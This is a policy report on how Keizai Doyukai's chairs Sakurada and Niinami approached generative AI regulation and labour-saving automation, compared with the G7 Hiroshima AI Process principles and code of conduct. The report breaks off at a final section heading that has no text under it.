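# Keizai Doyukai on generative AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

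## What are Keizai Doyukai and the Hiroshima AI Process?

Keizai Doyukai (the Japan Association of Corporate Executives) is a private association of Japanese business leaders that studies public policy and presses its views on the government. The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks among the G7 countries on generative AI, which is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or code on request. The talks began in May 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency and led to a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

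Keizai Doyukai had no formal part in the G7 talks. Its connection to them was through the Japanese government, which spent 2023 drafting international rules with its G7 partners. During that time, the association's chairs urged the government to regulate lightly and to treat generative AI as a way to ease Japan's labor shortage.

### An association of individuals

Eighty-three business leaders founded Keizai Doyukai in 1946 to help rebuild the Japanese economy, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Keizai Doyukai*, which puts the membership at about 1,400 top executives from some 950 corporations. Another profile, *Japan Association of Corporate Executives*, puts it at nearly 1,500 executives from around 1,000 corporations and adds that each member joins as an individual. Both membership figures are undated. The association also works on issues well beyond business, and set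 up a commission on the Japanese constitution that first met in 2001 and published reports in 2002 and 2003.

Keizai Doyukai differs from Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, mainly in that its members are individuals rather than organisations. Keidanren's members in April 2026 were 1,580 companies, 103 nationwide industry associations and the regional economic organisations of all 47 prefectures. It describes its job as establishing consensus in the business community on important issues, so it has to find positions that industries with conflicting interests can accept. It would also find it awkward to criticise its own member companies harshly. The chair of Keizai Doyukai can be blunter. In October 2024, for example, The Japan Times reported the then chair's view that managers who could not keep up with planned rises in the minimum wage "are unfit for their positions".

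Because of the same freedom, a statement from the chair commits no company to anything and is not a survey of what Japanese firms want. A chair's request for light regulation still reaches the people who write the rules, though they are free to ignore it. Fortune (2025) called Keizai Doyukai the country's second-biggest business lobby. The Japan Times counts it among the three major business groups, with Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the leaders of all three met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba together in October 2024.

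Keizai Doyukai has had three chairs since ChatGPT appeared. Kengo Sakurada, group chief executive of the insurer Sompo Holdings, became chair in 2019, according to his author's note in the World Economic Forum's *Great Resetにむけて果たすべき日本企業の役割*, an article on the role of Japanese companies after the pandemic. He was still in office on 25 April 2023. Takeshi Niinami, then president of the drinks maker Suntory Holdings, succeeded him that year and was chair for most of the period this report covers. He was due to move from president to chairman of Suntory in March 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Suntory Holdings Names Veep Torii as President*.

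Niinami resigned on 30 September 2025 during a police investigation into supplements he had bought, and Akio Yamaguchi succeeded him on 1 January 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *Keizai Doyukai Picks IBM's Yamaguchi as Chief*. Mutsuo Iwai, the senior vice chair, served as acting chair, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Prosecutors decided in May 2026 not to indict Niinami, who calls the allegations unfounded, according to Jiji Press' *Niinami Sees “Presumed Guilty” Problem in Japan* (2026).

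Yamaguchi is general manager and president of IBM Japan and had been a vice chair of the association since April 2022. He is the only one of the three from a technology company. Sakurada and Niinami ran businesses that would mostly be customers for generative AI, which is relevant to their comments on its use in the workplace.

### The New Capitalism Council

The chairs' most regular channel to the government on these questions was the Council of New Form of Capitalism Realization. "New capitalism" was the name that Fumio Kishida, prime minister from 2021 to 2024, gave to his economic programme. The council advised on the action plan for carrying out the programme, and the government revised that plan each June.

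The council's minutes of its seventeenth meeting (新しい資本主義実現会議, 2023) show how it worked. Kishida presided, with the minister for new capitalism and the chief cabinet secretary as his deputies. The heads of the three business groups, the president of the trade union confederation Rengo, several company executives and investors, and academics also attended. The secretariat had sent out its background material and a list of issues beforehand and did not present them at the meeting. Members spoke in turn, and at the end reporters came in to hear Kishida say what the government would do next.

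Fourteen outside members, a guest lawyer and several ministers had to speak within the hour, so nobody had more than a few minutes. Ten of the members also handed in written papers. The Keizai Doyukai chair's papers are short and signed in the association's name. For example, in *第15回新しい資本主義実現会議にあたっての意見* (2023), his opinion for the 29 March meeting, Sakurada told the government to judge its programme by results, such as what happened to average wages at small firms that received subsidies, instead of listing the subsidies it had paid out.

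These papers are the best evidence of what the association's chairs wanted from the government on AI. Each has a date, a signature and a known audience, and readers can compare it with the minutes of the meeting. The minutes are less reliable for exact wording because they are a summary, not a transcript. Interviews and press conferences add some detail, but usually only a sentence or two remains in a news story.

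One weakness of the papers is that the chairs wrote to an agenda the government chose. On 25 April 2023 the subjects were innovation and how easily firms can start up and close down. Sakurada raised four points that day: generative AI, the personal guarantees that banks demand from business owners, the rules on stock options, and the listing of executives' home addresses in the company register. When a chair leaves a subject out, it may only mean that the government had not asked about it. This caution applies especially to the G7 documents, which no paper in the main series took as its subject.

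### Japan in the spring of 2023

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Japanese politicians responded within months. In April 2023 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a white paper on AI that proposed a new national strategy. That month Kishida met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told the council on 25 April that they had discussed privacy, copyright and the need for international rules.

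That meeting gives a fair picture of Japanese establishment opinion at the time, which was mostly enthusiastic. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, said that Japanese executives had grasped this technology faster than any earlier digital one. He wanted Japan to build its own large language models, even if they ran a year or two behind the leaders, and estimated that the computing power would require tens of billions of yen or more in public investment. Kentaro Kawabe, chairman of the internet group Z Holdings, thought it more sensible for Japan to use existing models and become one of the world's great users of AI.

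The members disagreed on regulation. Kawabe opposed restrictions in advance and asked for a single set of government principles, since three parts of the government had each issued their own. Sakurada asked the government to restrict particular harmful uses and otherwise leave research and development alone. Tomoko Yoshino of Rengo wanted safety put first and rules on privacy and human rights settled in advance, because AI can make biased or mistaken judgements and leak confidential data.

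The link between AI and the labour shortage was already common ground. Haruka Mera, who runs the crowdfunding company Readyfor, suggested that a tool like ChatGPT could keep elderly people company where care homes lack staff. Yuri Okina, an economist who chairs the Japan Research Institute, expected short-handed businesses to adopt the technology to raise productivity. Kishida repeated the point in his closing remarks. When Niinami later made labour-saving a central theme, he was developing an argument that the prime minister had already accepted and that did not originate with Keizai Doyukai.

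The government then created a body specifically for AI, the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議, 2023), which first met on 11 May 2023 with Matsuo in the chair. Its eight members were four academics, a lawyer and three company heads, including the chief executive of Sony Research. The heads of Keizai Doyukai, Keidanren and the chamber of commerce were not members. Keizai Doyukai's route to the prime minister on AI therefore remained the broader economic council, which also dealt with other subjects.

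The minutes of that first meeting, which do not attribute remarks to individual members, record mixed views on regulation. One member wanted to rely on non-binding guidance as far as possible, in step with other countries. Another thought the debate over law versus no law had become unproductive. This member argued that reasonable legislation against serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could make business more predictable for companies, but that detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

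In The Japan Times' translation, Kishida said that AI "has the potential to change the economy and society positively" but also carries risks. He added that other countries were also looking for a balance, and that Japan, as president of the G7, had to lead in making common rules. The council published a provisional summary of the issues on 26 May.

### The Hiroshima AI Process, 2023–2025

The G7's digital and technology ministers had already agreed at the end of April 2023 to set up a forum on generative AI, as Japan's communications minister told the AI Strategy Council. At their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders named it the Hiroshima AI Process. In their communiqué of 20 May, which the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023) quoted at length, they told ministers to set it up through a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year. They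 suggested topics such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence were to cooperate in the work.

The G7 was motivated partly by a desire to lead in writing the rules for AI, as countries including China were developing the technology fast, according to Shiraishi (白石, 2023) in *【1分解説】広島AIプロセスとは？*, an explainer from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. European governments stressed regulation while Japan stressed progress and use, and Shiraishi noted that agreement might take time.

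After about five months of work, on 30 October 2023 the G7 published eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, along with a longer code of conduct. On 1 December it added a version of the principles for everyone involved with AI, including those who only deploy or use it, with a twelfth principle. The December version matters to Keizai Doyukai because it applies to all its members. Most of them run companies that will never build a frontier model, so the October documents addressed few of them directly. In December the G7 leaders endorsed both sets of principles and the code of conduct as part of the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which also includes an OECD report on generative AI and plans for joint projects.

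In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to win support from governments beyond the G7. The group had grown to 55 countries and regions by September 2025, according to *AIの現状と課題* (Watanabe, 2025), a set of slides on the state of AI and its problems. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

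The code and the reporting are both voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, puts legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. In 2024, Japan's communications and economy ministries incorporated the G7 principles and code into their AI Guidelines for Business, which also rely on companies' own initiative. The AI law that the Diet passed in 2025 provides for further guidelines in line with international norms and, according to Watanabe, leaves room for voluntary efforts by business.

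Sakurada's paper of April 2023 came before all of this, so anything it shares with the G7 documents cannot be a response to them. Niinami, by contrast, was chair when the G7 published the principles and the code, and was still chair when the OECD began collecting reports.

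## What rules for generative AI did Keizai Doyukai ask for in April 2023?

Kengo Sakurada, then the chair, asked for very few rules. In the opinion he handed to the New Capitalism Council on 25 April 2023, he wanted the government to restrict only uses of generative AI with a socially undesirable intent, and not its development. He also wanted the government to find out how companies were using the technology, to help the public decide which uses were undesirable. His requests on AI fill two short paragraphs, and he did not name any use he would ban.

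### Sakurada's paper

Sakurada argued in his paper that Japan cannot keep growing without innovation, so society should actively accept new technologies such as generative AI instead of being blindly wary of them. He wrote that growth comes from the free thinking and ingenuity of companies and researchers, and concluded that regulation should be minimal as a matter of principle. Some countries, which he did not name, were considering broad rules for generative AI, but he thought Japan should not restrict its development or use too readily.

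Sakurada wanted the public to debate which purposes for using generative AI were unacceptable. To inform that debate, he asked the government to survey how private companies were using the technology and publish the results. He expected that companies could also use the results to copy each other's good ideas. He did not say who would run the survey, whether companies would have to answer, or whether the results would name them.

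A survey of companies would miss fraudulent uses of AI, because fraudsters don't answer surveys. It would work better for finding questionable practices in ordinary businesses. For example, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants might report this openly, without realizing that the public objects.

According to the council's minutes, Sakurada said at the meeting that the government should draw up a limited list of undesirable purposes and restrict only those, because companies could then more easily predict what the law allowed. His written version contains neither the list nor the argument about predictability. Companies can check their plans against a closed list, but a harmful use nobody has thought of stays outside it until the government adds it, and in April 2023 ChatGPT had been public for less than five months.

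Sakurada's requests also went beyond what the government had proposed. In that day's draft discussion points (*論点案*), the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) said the government would watch how the technology and the international debate developed before judging whether Japan needed general AI regulation. Sakurada endorsed all the discussion points and added his view of what any rules should cover. The Cabinet Secretariat also presented generative AI as a response to the labour shortage, an argument Sakurada did not make in his remarks on AI.

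Sakurada submitted the paper almost a month before the Hiroshima summit, so it cannot be a response to the G7 process, and it does not mention the G7. He could have known that AI would be on the summit's agenda, because Kishida had said on 19 April that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT and that "international rules need to be created" (BusinessWorld, *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda*, 2023).

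### What the other members said

Sakurada's enthusiasm was typical of that meeting, but he was more unusual in saying what form the rules should take. Masakazu Tokura of Keidanren said others had already covered generative AI, so he talked about recycling and the entertainment industry instead. Ken Kobayashi of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry called the technology irreversible, said companies had to adapt to it, and urged the government to take an active part in writing international rules.

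Kentaro Kawabe of Z Holdings made the proposal closest to Sakurada's, a single set of government principles. In his own paper, he suggested modelling them on the science-fiction "laws of robotics" and putting the Digital Agency in charge. Every company would decide for itself how to apply Kawabe's principles to its conduct, whereas Sakurada's list would prohibit a few things and offer no guidance about the rest.

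Several members raised problems that had little to do with anyone's intentions. Kazuhiko Toyama, who chairs a management consultancy and was already using generative AI at work, said it made a poor boss but an extremely good subordinate, and that much white-collar work would therefore disappear. Yumiko Murakami, a venture investor, cited research that AI could take over more than 40 per cent of the tasks in clerical and managerial jobs, but added that technology also creates occupations. Rengo wanted training as well as safety rules, so that AI would not make jobs worse or divide workers between good jobs and bad ones. Yuri Okina wanted the government to settle the copyright questions. Haruka Mera, who was otherwise enthusiastic, thought Japan should start discussing industry norms and legislation now, in case developers built AI with general human-level abilities.

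Sakurada's rule would not apply to a company that replaces its clerks with software, because its purpose is an ordinary commercial one. He may well have thought that employment policy should deal with the consequences. Still, his proposal addressed only a small part of what worried the people in the room.

### Use-based regulation and two test cases

Sakurada was asking for a form of use-based regulation, which restricts what people do with a technology but not its development. The American policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly defines the approach as policing illicit uses of AI rather than the development of AI systems. He does not oppose it, but he argues that such rules can easily become onerous and that even well-designed ones are not enough for the most advanced systems.

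Use-based rules can apply regardless of intent. For example, a government could require human checks whenever a hospital uses AI for diagnosis. Sakurada chose a narrower version, in which the user's aim determines whether the law applies.

Sakurada's rule works as he wanted when the intent to harm is plain. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program to call a man's mother and ask her, in her son's voice, to transfer money. Any list of undesirable purposes would include impersonating people to get money, so the rule would cover this call. A film studio could still use the same program for dubbing, and the program's maker would have no new duties.

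It may not add much, since fraud is already a crime and the police still have to find the caller. It also does nothing to make the next call harder. Ball points out that software can be copied and scaled up without limit, so people who misuse it may overwhelm society's defences. He also lists safeguards that only the developer of an advanced model can take primary responsibility for, such as making the model harder to trick into ignoring its restrictions.

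Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can mix two of the products, the chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and the fumes injure her. The shop wanted to help its customers and sell more products. No list of undesirable purposes would include that, so Sakurada's rule would not cover this case, even if the shop never tested the chatbot.

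Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, observe the same difficulty in areas such as criminal law and copyright, where liability often depends on what the actor intended. Present AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so laws that require intent may shield the use of AI from liability. Ayres and Balkin recommend objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects of people, regardless of intent.

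### Can existing law deal with the accidents?

Sakurada could reply that he was discussing new restrictions and that Japanese law already covers accidents. He did not make this argument in the paper or at the meeting, but he also did not ask the government to relieve companies of their ordinary liability. The reply has some merit, because Article 709 of the Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause through negligence, without proof that they intended it.

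The economy ministry (METI) explained how this applies to AI in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026). The injured person has to show that the other party could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it, and that this failure infringed a legally protected interest and caused the loss. In the chatbot case, a court would probably ask whether the shop knew that chatbots give false answers, and whether it had tested this one on safety questions or blocked them.

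Negligence is harder to prove when no employee was involved. METI distinguishes AI that assists a person, who makes the final decision, from AI that a business relies on in place of human judgement. When the AI only assists, a court can examine the decision of the person who used it. A chatbot that answers customers by itself looks more like a substitute for human judgement, and METI concedes that negligence is difficult to determine in such cases because perhaps nobody at the company decided on the particular answer.

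The shop might also try to blame the customer. METI cites a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment about a driver who followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car. The court found the manufacturers not liable, partly because the driver was best placed to judge whether the road was safe. That reasoning seems weaker for the chatbot, because most customers cannot judge the chemistry the way a driver can judge a road by looking at it.

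Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, so the customer would not have to prove negligence. In Japan, however, the law covers only movable goods, so a robot with faulty software can count as a defective product, but a chatbot on a website cannot. The European Union has extended its rules to software. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied the European change and what it might mean for Japanese law, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

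So the customer may have a claim, but a difficult one. This is also a problem for Sakurada's argument about predictability. An honest company is more likely to worry about paying for its software's mistakes than about a ban on fraud, and a list of forbidden purposes doesn't help with that worry. When METI announced the guidance in April 2026, three years after Sakurada's paper, it said businesses had cited unclear liability as one reason for hesitating to develop or introduce AI.

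Japanese policy has nevertheless stayed close to his general preference. METI describes it as a combination of existing law and non-binding guidance, with new legal rules only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. The guidance can have some legal effect. A company that follows the government's AI Guidelines for Business may find it easier to show that it was not negligent, though following them is not conclusive proof. The similarity does not show that Keizai Doyukai influenced the policy, since many others in business and government also wanted light regulation.

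### Objections from publishers and NTT

On 17 May 2023, three weeks after Sakurada's paper, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association objected to how developers train generative AI in its *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023). The association was addressing the government and AI companies and did not mention Keizai Doyukai, but its complaint applies to a weakness in any rule that leaves development free. Developers train their models on huge numbers of news articles, usually without asking. If this harms publishers, the harm is done during development, even though the developer's purpose is to build a useful product.

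Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018, in principle lets companies collect and use copyrighted works to develop AI without permission. The publishers' association contrasted this with the European Union, where copyright owners can refuse commercial use, and with Britain, which allowed it only for research. It argued that legislators in 2018 had been thinking mainly of Japanese search engines and had not foreseen software that could write its own articles.

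Article 30-4 has an exception for uses that "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The association thought this could apply to news, because newspapers sell access to their archives and license articles for AI development, and a developer who takes the same articles for free may damage that market. It also wanted rules requiring developers to disclose whose content they had used, since publishers could not otherwise find out. Sakurada did not discuss copyright, but his demand that the government not restrict development lightly appears to conflict with the disclosure rules the association wanted.

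In April 2024, the telecommunications company NTT and the newspaper group Yomiuri Shimbun Holdings raised a broader objection in their *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*. They argued that people cannot fully control generative AI, so both technology and law must restrain it. Nobody can guarantee that its answers are accurate, yet they are easy to read and sound confident, so people are easily fooled. The companies also worried that generative AI could supply endless misleading material to online businesses that compete for attention. They wrote that, in the worst case, democracy and social order could collapse and wars could follow, but they offered no evidence of how likely that was.

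NTT and Yomiuri's practical proposals were milder than this suggests. They called AI indispensable and opposed excessive limits on developing or using it. They wanted binding laws without delay in high-risk areas, especially elections and security, and caution over AI in schools. For other areas, they proposed starting with non-binding rules, because legislation takes time, and adding technical measures such as Originator Profile, which shows who published a piece of online content.

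Their restrictions on elections and security also regulate use, but they depend on where people use the technology, not why. Sakurada's rule would not cover a campaign worker who in good faith spreads a chatbot's false claim about polling hours, but a law on AI in elections could. For cases like the shop's chatbot, NTT and Yomiuri also wanted the government to consider a framework in which the business that deals directly with users reduces and absorbs the risks of generative AI. Many of Keizai Doyukai's members run businesses of that kind.

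## Why did Niinami treat generative AI as a productivity opportunity?

Takeshi Niinami, who succeeded Sakurada in 2023, believed that Japan was short of workers and that the shortage would get worse. He expected people whose routine work was taken over by software to find other jobs, often better paid, because so many employers were looking for staff. He therefore wanted companies to automate whatever they could, and he proposed a steep rise in the minimum wage, announced years ahead, to push them to do so. Generative AI was a small part of this plan. Most of his papers for the New Capitalism Council gave AI a sentence or two, and his fullest case for automation did not mention it.

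### AI in Niinami's council papers

Niinami first raised AI in connection with health care. In *第21回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (新浪, 2023), his opinion for the meeting of 31 August 2023, he asked for bold deregulation to speed up the use of AI and data in that field. He worried about employees who also look after elderly relatives, since care services lacked staff. Preventing illness would let more older people work and reduce the care their families had to provide. He also warned that AI uses a great deal of electricity, and asked the government to hurry the restart of nuclear plants that had passed safety checks.

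His next paper, *第22回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2023), dealt with AI as an industry. Niinami wanted concentrated investment, partly with public money, in quantum technology, biotechnology and AI because of Japan's growing "digital deficit", meaning that Japan pays foreign companies more for digital services than it earns from selling its own.

In October 2023, Niinami wrote in *第23回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* that generative AI suits older workers because using it starts with a question, and they have long experience to draw on. He asked government and business to provide retraining. He didn't explain further, but the idea that experience helps is plausible. A retired loan officer would know what to ask about a borrower's accounts, and might notice when the answer was wrong. But at the same meeting, Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon, said that writing good instructions for generative AI was very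 difficult and that she wasn't very good at it herself. She wanted AI to write them.

Niinami's most direct claim about AI and productivity was that AI was likely to improve efficiency relatively strongly in services, which make up about 70 per cent of Japan's GDP. He made it in *第25回新しい資本主義実現会議 提出資料* (2024), his paper for the 26 March meeting, citing the government's background material. He also asked for more generative AI training for people of roughly fifty and over, so that they could use their experience.

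By 2025 he was writing more about national competition. In *第31回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025), for the February meeting, he listed AI among a few strategic technologies Japan should concentrate on. In April, in *第33回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025), he asked the government to update its rules on data and personal information to encourage AI use. In June, in *第35回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025), he wanted Japan to make full use of humanoid robots and AI to address the labour shortage, and complained that it was far behind the United States and China.

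He left AI out of two other papers, *第28回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2024) and *第34回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025). He also tended to omit it when he had only a minute or two to speak. In October 2023 he talked about healthy ageing, changing careers and losses at a public fund for cultural exports (新しい資本主義実現会議, 2023). In April 2025 he talked about flexible employment contracts, the minimum wage and the falling number of doctoral students (新しい資本主義実現会議, 2025). AI mattered less to him than wages and the movement of workers between jobs.

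### How a higher minimum wage is supposed to work

Niinami set out the argument most fully in *第24回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2024), his paper for 27 February 2024. Under his plan, the government first publishes a path for raising the minimum wage to ¥1,500 an hour and then towards ¥2,000. Employers can then compare the price of a machine with the higher wages they will have to pay several years ahead. Niinami expected them to automate what they could and raise pay for work that still needs people, which would draw workers into those jobs. He also expected more firms to close because they could neither invest nor pay the higher wages. He wanted retraining and a safety net to help their employees into better-paid work.

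Niinami called the labour shortage a good opportunity for this change. The timing matters because, in a country with high unemployment, the same policy could leave many people with no job to move to.

In this invented example, a small hotel can rent software for ¥900,000 a year to answer booking enquiries and draft invoices, which saves 700 hours of staff time. If staff earn ¥1,000 an hour, those hours cost the hotel ¥700,000, so it would lose ¥200,000 a year by renting the software. At ¥1,500 an hour, they cost ¥1,050,000, so it would gain ¥150,000. The hotel breaks even at a wage of about ¥1,286 an hour.

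With a subscription, though, the owner doesn't need a forecast, because she can wait to sign up until wages have passed ¥1,286. The published path matters more when she has to pay in advance. Suppose a check-in machine costs ¥4.5 million, lasts five years and saves the same 700 hours a year. If the wage stays at ¥1,000, the machine saves ¥3.5 million and she loses ¥1 million. If the wage is ¥1,100 in the first year and rises by ¥100 a year to ¥1,500 in the fifth, the machine saves ¥4.55 million and barely pays for itself, ignoring interest. She would buy it only if she believed the government would keep to the path.

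So the argument seems to fit machines better than generative AI, which companies can often rent by the month. But retraining staff and reorganising their work around the software cost money at the start, and the path would still help there.

The hotel must also be able to use the hours it saves, which at 700 a year come to about two a day. If it saves them in scattered minutes at a front desk that somebody has to staff anyway, its wage bill may not fall. A hotel that cannot fill a job vacancy has more use for the time.

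Another difficulty is that the minimum wage mostly affects people who don't use AI much. The OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* found that managers, professionals and high earners were more likely to use AI at work, and people in elementary occupations less likely. Raising the minimum wage makes it more expensive to employ a cleaner, but has little direct effect on what a company pays a manager to write a report.

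### The changing deadline

Niinami kept the figure of ¥1,500 throughout, but he changed the deadline twice.

| Paper | Deadline for ¥1,500 | Implied date | Asked for a path to ¥2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niinami, August 2023 | 5 years | August 2028 | No |
| Niinami, February 2024 | 5 years | February 2029 | Yes |
| Niinami, March 2024 | 3 years | March 2027 | Yes |
| Niinami, June 2024 | 3 years | June 2027 | Yes |
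| Niinami, February 2025 | 5 years | February 2030 | No |
| Niinami, May 2025 | 5 years | May 2030 | No |
| Niinami, June 2025 | 5 years | June 2030 | No |

The national average minimum wage had only just reached about ¥1,000 in 2023. Raising it to ¥1,500 would take increases of about 8.4 per cent a year over five years, or about 14.5 per cent a year over three. In March 2024 the government was aiming to reach ¥1,500 by the mid-2030s. Niinami did not explain in the papers why he shortened his deadline or why he later lengthened it. He was only an adviser, so these changes did not themselves alter what employers could expect. Still, his argument depends on employers trusting a date, and his own date moved by about three years between June 2024 and June 2025.

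The minimum wage has risen more slowly than he wanted. In Kyoto, it rose by a record ¥64 to ¥1,122 in November 2025, according to the Kyoto Chamber of Commerce and Industry. At that rate, Kyoto would need about six more years to reach ¥1,500.

### Would small firms invest or close?

The other business groups were less keen. Ken Kobayashi of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the council in April 2025 that over 70 per cent of small and medium-sized firms considered the ¥1,500 target impossible or difficult to meet. About a fifth of small regional firms said they would consider closing if the minimum rose by 7.3 per cent that year. Firms have a reason to exaggerate the effects of a cost they oppose, but even half that number would be a lot of closures. Keidanren also warned against unreasonable targets, since the law punishes employers who pay less than the minimum.

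In March 2024 Niinami wrote that bankruptcies caused by staff shortages were unavoidable, and that the government should review, and perhaps abolish, subsidies that keep uncompetitive firms going. But he also asked for stricter enforcement of the laws that protect subcontractors from powerful buyers, so that firms could more easily pass labour costs on to customers and pay higher wages.

Kazuhiko Toyama, the consultancy chairman, went further at the April 2025 meeting. Citing his own experience of running regional businesses, he said that if a 7 per cent rise did close a fifth of small firms, wages at such businesses would certainly go up, and he offered to bet his life on it. Niinami backed him on the minimum wage.

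In June 2025 Niinami cited Tokushima prefecture as evidence. It had raised its minimum wage by ¥84 in the previous fiscal year, when the national average rose by ¥51. In March 2025 real wages there were 5.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, their eighth monthly rise in a row, while real wages nationally were falling. Bankruptcies and the ratio of job openings to applicants had not changed much.

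This is encouraging, but it covers only one prefecture over a few months. The eight months of rises ending in March began in August, and new minimum wages in Japan normally take effect in October or later, so something else must have started the rises unless employers acted early. Niinami also gave no figures on whether Tokushima's firms had bought more software or machines, which is the step his argument most depends on. He did ask for further analysis.

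### Firms with nobody who understands the software

In October 2023, Niinami wrote that small firms wanting to automate lack money, know-how and, above all, employees who understand digital technology. He proposed moving experienced older staff from large companies to small ones, with government help in matching them. In February 2025, he added that regional universities and technical colleges should train people of all ages in digital skills.

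Toyama disagreed about the older staff and preferred to send young people. He told the council that regional firms would have to use AI, and that it was a bit painful to have people who were getting on in years teach them management. Yumiko Murakami, the venture investor, had been more hopeful in October 2023. She cited OECD research in which Japanese people aged 55 and over had the highest basic skills in the world for their age, so they should be able to learn. They may still need to learn a good deal, because someone can know a trade well without knowing how to install software in a ten-person company.

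Yuri Okina told the council in May 2025 that labour-saving investment works only if small firms rework their processes and management at the same time. The hotel in the illustration would save little labour if its staff still copied every booking into a paper ledger.

Small firms do use generative AI less. In March 2026 the research company Teikoku Databank surveyed 10,312 Japanese firms and found that 34.5 per cent used it, according to *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative AI* (Kyodo News, 2026). The share was 63.6 per cent among firms with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6 per cent among those with five or fewer. The minimum wage affects small firms most, so they should be ahead if it were the main reason to adopt AI. Their lack of skills could be hiding the effect, so the survey doesn't refute Niinami, but it suggests that higher wages alone would not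 be enough.

Nearly 90 per cent of firms using generative AI reported benefits such as better efficiency, and smaller companies appeared to benefit more, probably because they have few staff. This is the survey's best support for Niinami's view, although the firms were judging their own success. The most common use was writing, summarising and proofreading, at 45.1 per cent of users. Half of all respondents worried about accuracy.

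Some firms also said that younger workers no longer develop because AI does the basic tasks. That is a problem for Niinami's idea about experience. The loan officer can question the software's answer because he spent years reading accounts himself, and his successors may not get that practice.

### How much does AI add to productivity?

In *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026), the economist Masayuki Morikawa used a survey of workers to estimate the gain in Japan. Just over 20 per cent of them used AI in their jobs, and those workers were on average 6 per cent more productive across all their work, including the work they did without AI. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of a little over 1 per cent for the whole economy.

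Morikawa expects labour productivity growth to speed up by about 0.2 percentage points a year over the next several years. Half of this would come from more workers using AI and getting better at it, and half from its use in research and development. He considers the increase fairly large because productivity has been growing by less than 0.5 per cent a year. But he calls the estimate a mechanical calculation with considerable uncertainty.

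Niinami was therefore probably right that AI would raise productivity, but the gains could pay for only a small part of the wages he wanted. One year's 8.4 per cent rise would exceed the average user's 6 per cent gain, and another rise would follow the next year. Most of the money would have to come from higher prices, other investment or lower profits.

Morikawa also found that manufacturers used AI more than other businesses, and that research and development was the largest single use. Niinami had hoped for gains in services. Hotels and restaurants may still gain more than factories once they adopt AI, but they were not yet using it heavily. Morikawa did not test whether a published path for wages makes firms invest, so this claim, which is central to Niinami's argument, remains a reasonable guess.

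### What happens to the workers?

In late 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun asked 41 leaders of major Japanese companies how generative AI would affect their workforces over the next decade. According to The Star's *AI will reduce Japan's workforce in next 10 years, executives say*, 18 expected to employ fewer people, including five who expected a cut of at least 10 per cent. Fifteen expected no effect. Many thought AI would replace people in data entry, document preparation and call centres.

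Only one executive in the poll, Makoto Tani of the restaurant group Skylark, expected to employ more people. He thought AI would raise productivity, which would let the company open new restaurants and hire staff for them. This is the outcome Niinami hoped for. The poll covers too few companies to forecast national employment, and a company can shrink its workforce without dismissals by not replacing people who retire.

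Niinami's plan would retrain, for example, a 52-year-old who enters data for an insurer that no longer needs him. It would use a public job database to show him what other employers pay, and move him into work that is short of people, such as care. Niinami conceded in March 2024 that existing retraining did little for such workers. It was mostly for employees of large companies and aimed to make them better at their present jobs.

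The move might also mean a pay cut. Kentaro Kawabe thought it obvious that generative AI would force some people to change jobs, and he pointed out to the council that official prices hold down the wages of many essential workers. A care home that is short of staff cannot raise its prices to offer better pay. Okina wanted the government to raise the official prices for medical care, nursing care and childcare. Niinami proposed separate, higher minimum wages for essential workers in June 2025, but care homes would need the money to pay them.

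Niinami did not expect people like Hiroyuki to fill all the vacancies, even with retraining and better pay. He wrote in February 2024 that care and childcare would obviously still be short of workers, and that Japan should bring in more from abroad.

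## How did Keizai Doyukai's position compare with the Hiroshima principles and code?

Neither Keizai Doyukai's chairs nor the G7 proposed binding rules for the development of generative AI, but the G7 asked much more of the companies that build it. Under the Hiroshima code of conduct, developers should test a system before they release it, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what they find. Kengo Sakurada had wanted the government to leave development alone and restrict only ill-intentioned uses. This comparison is an inference, because the council papers, minutes and news stories consulted contain no statement by the association or its chairs on the G7 texts.

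### What the silence means

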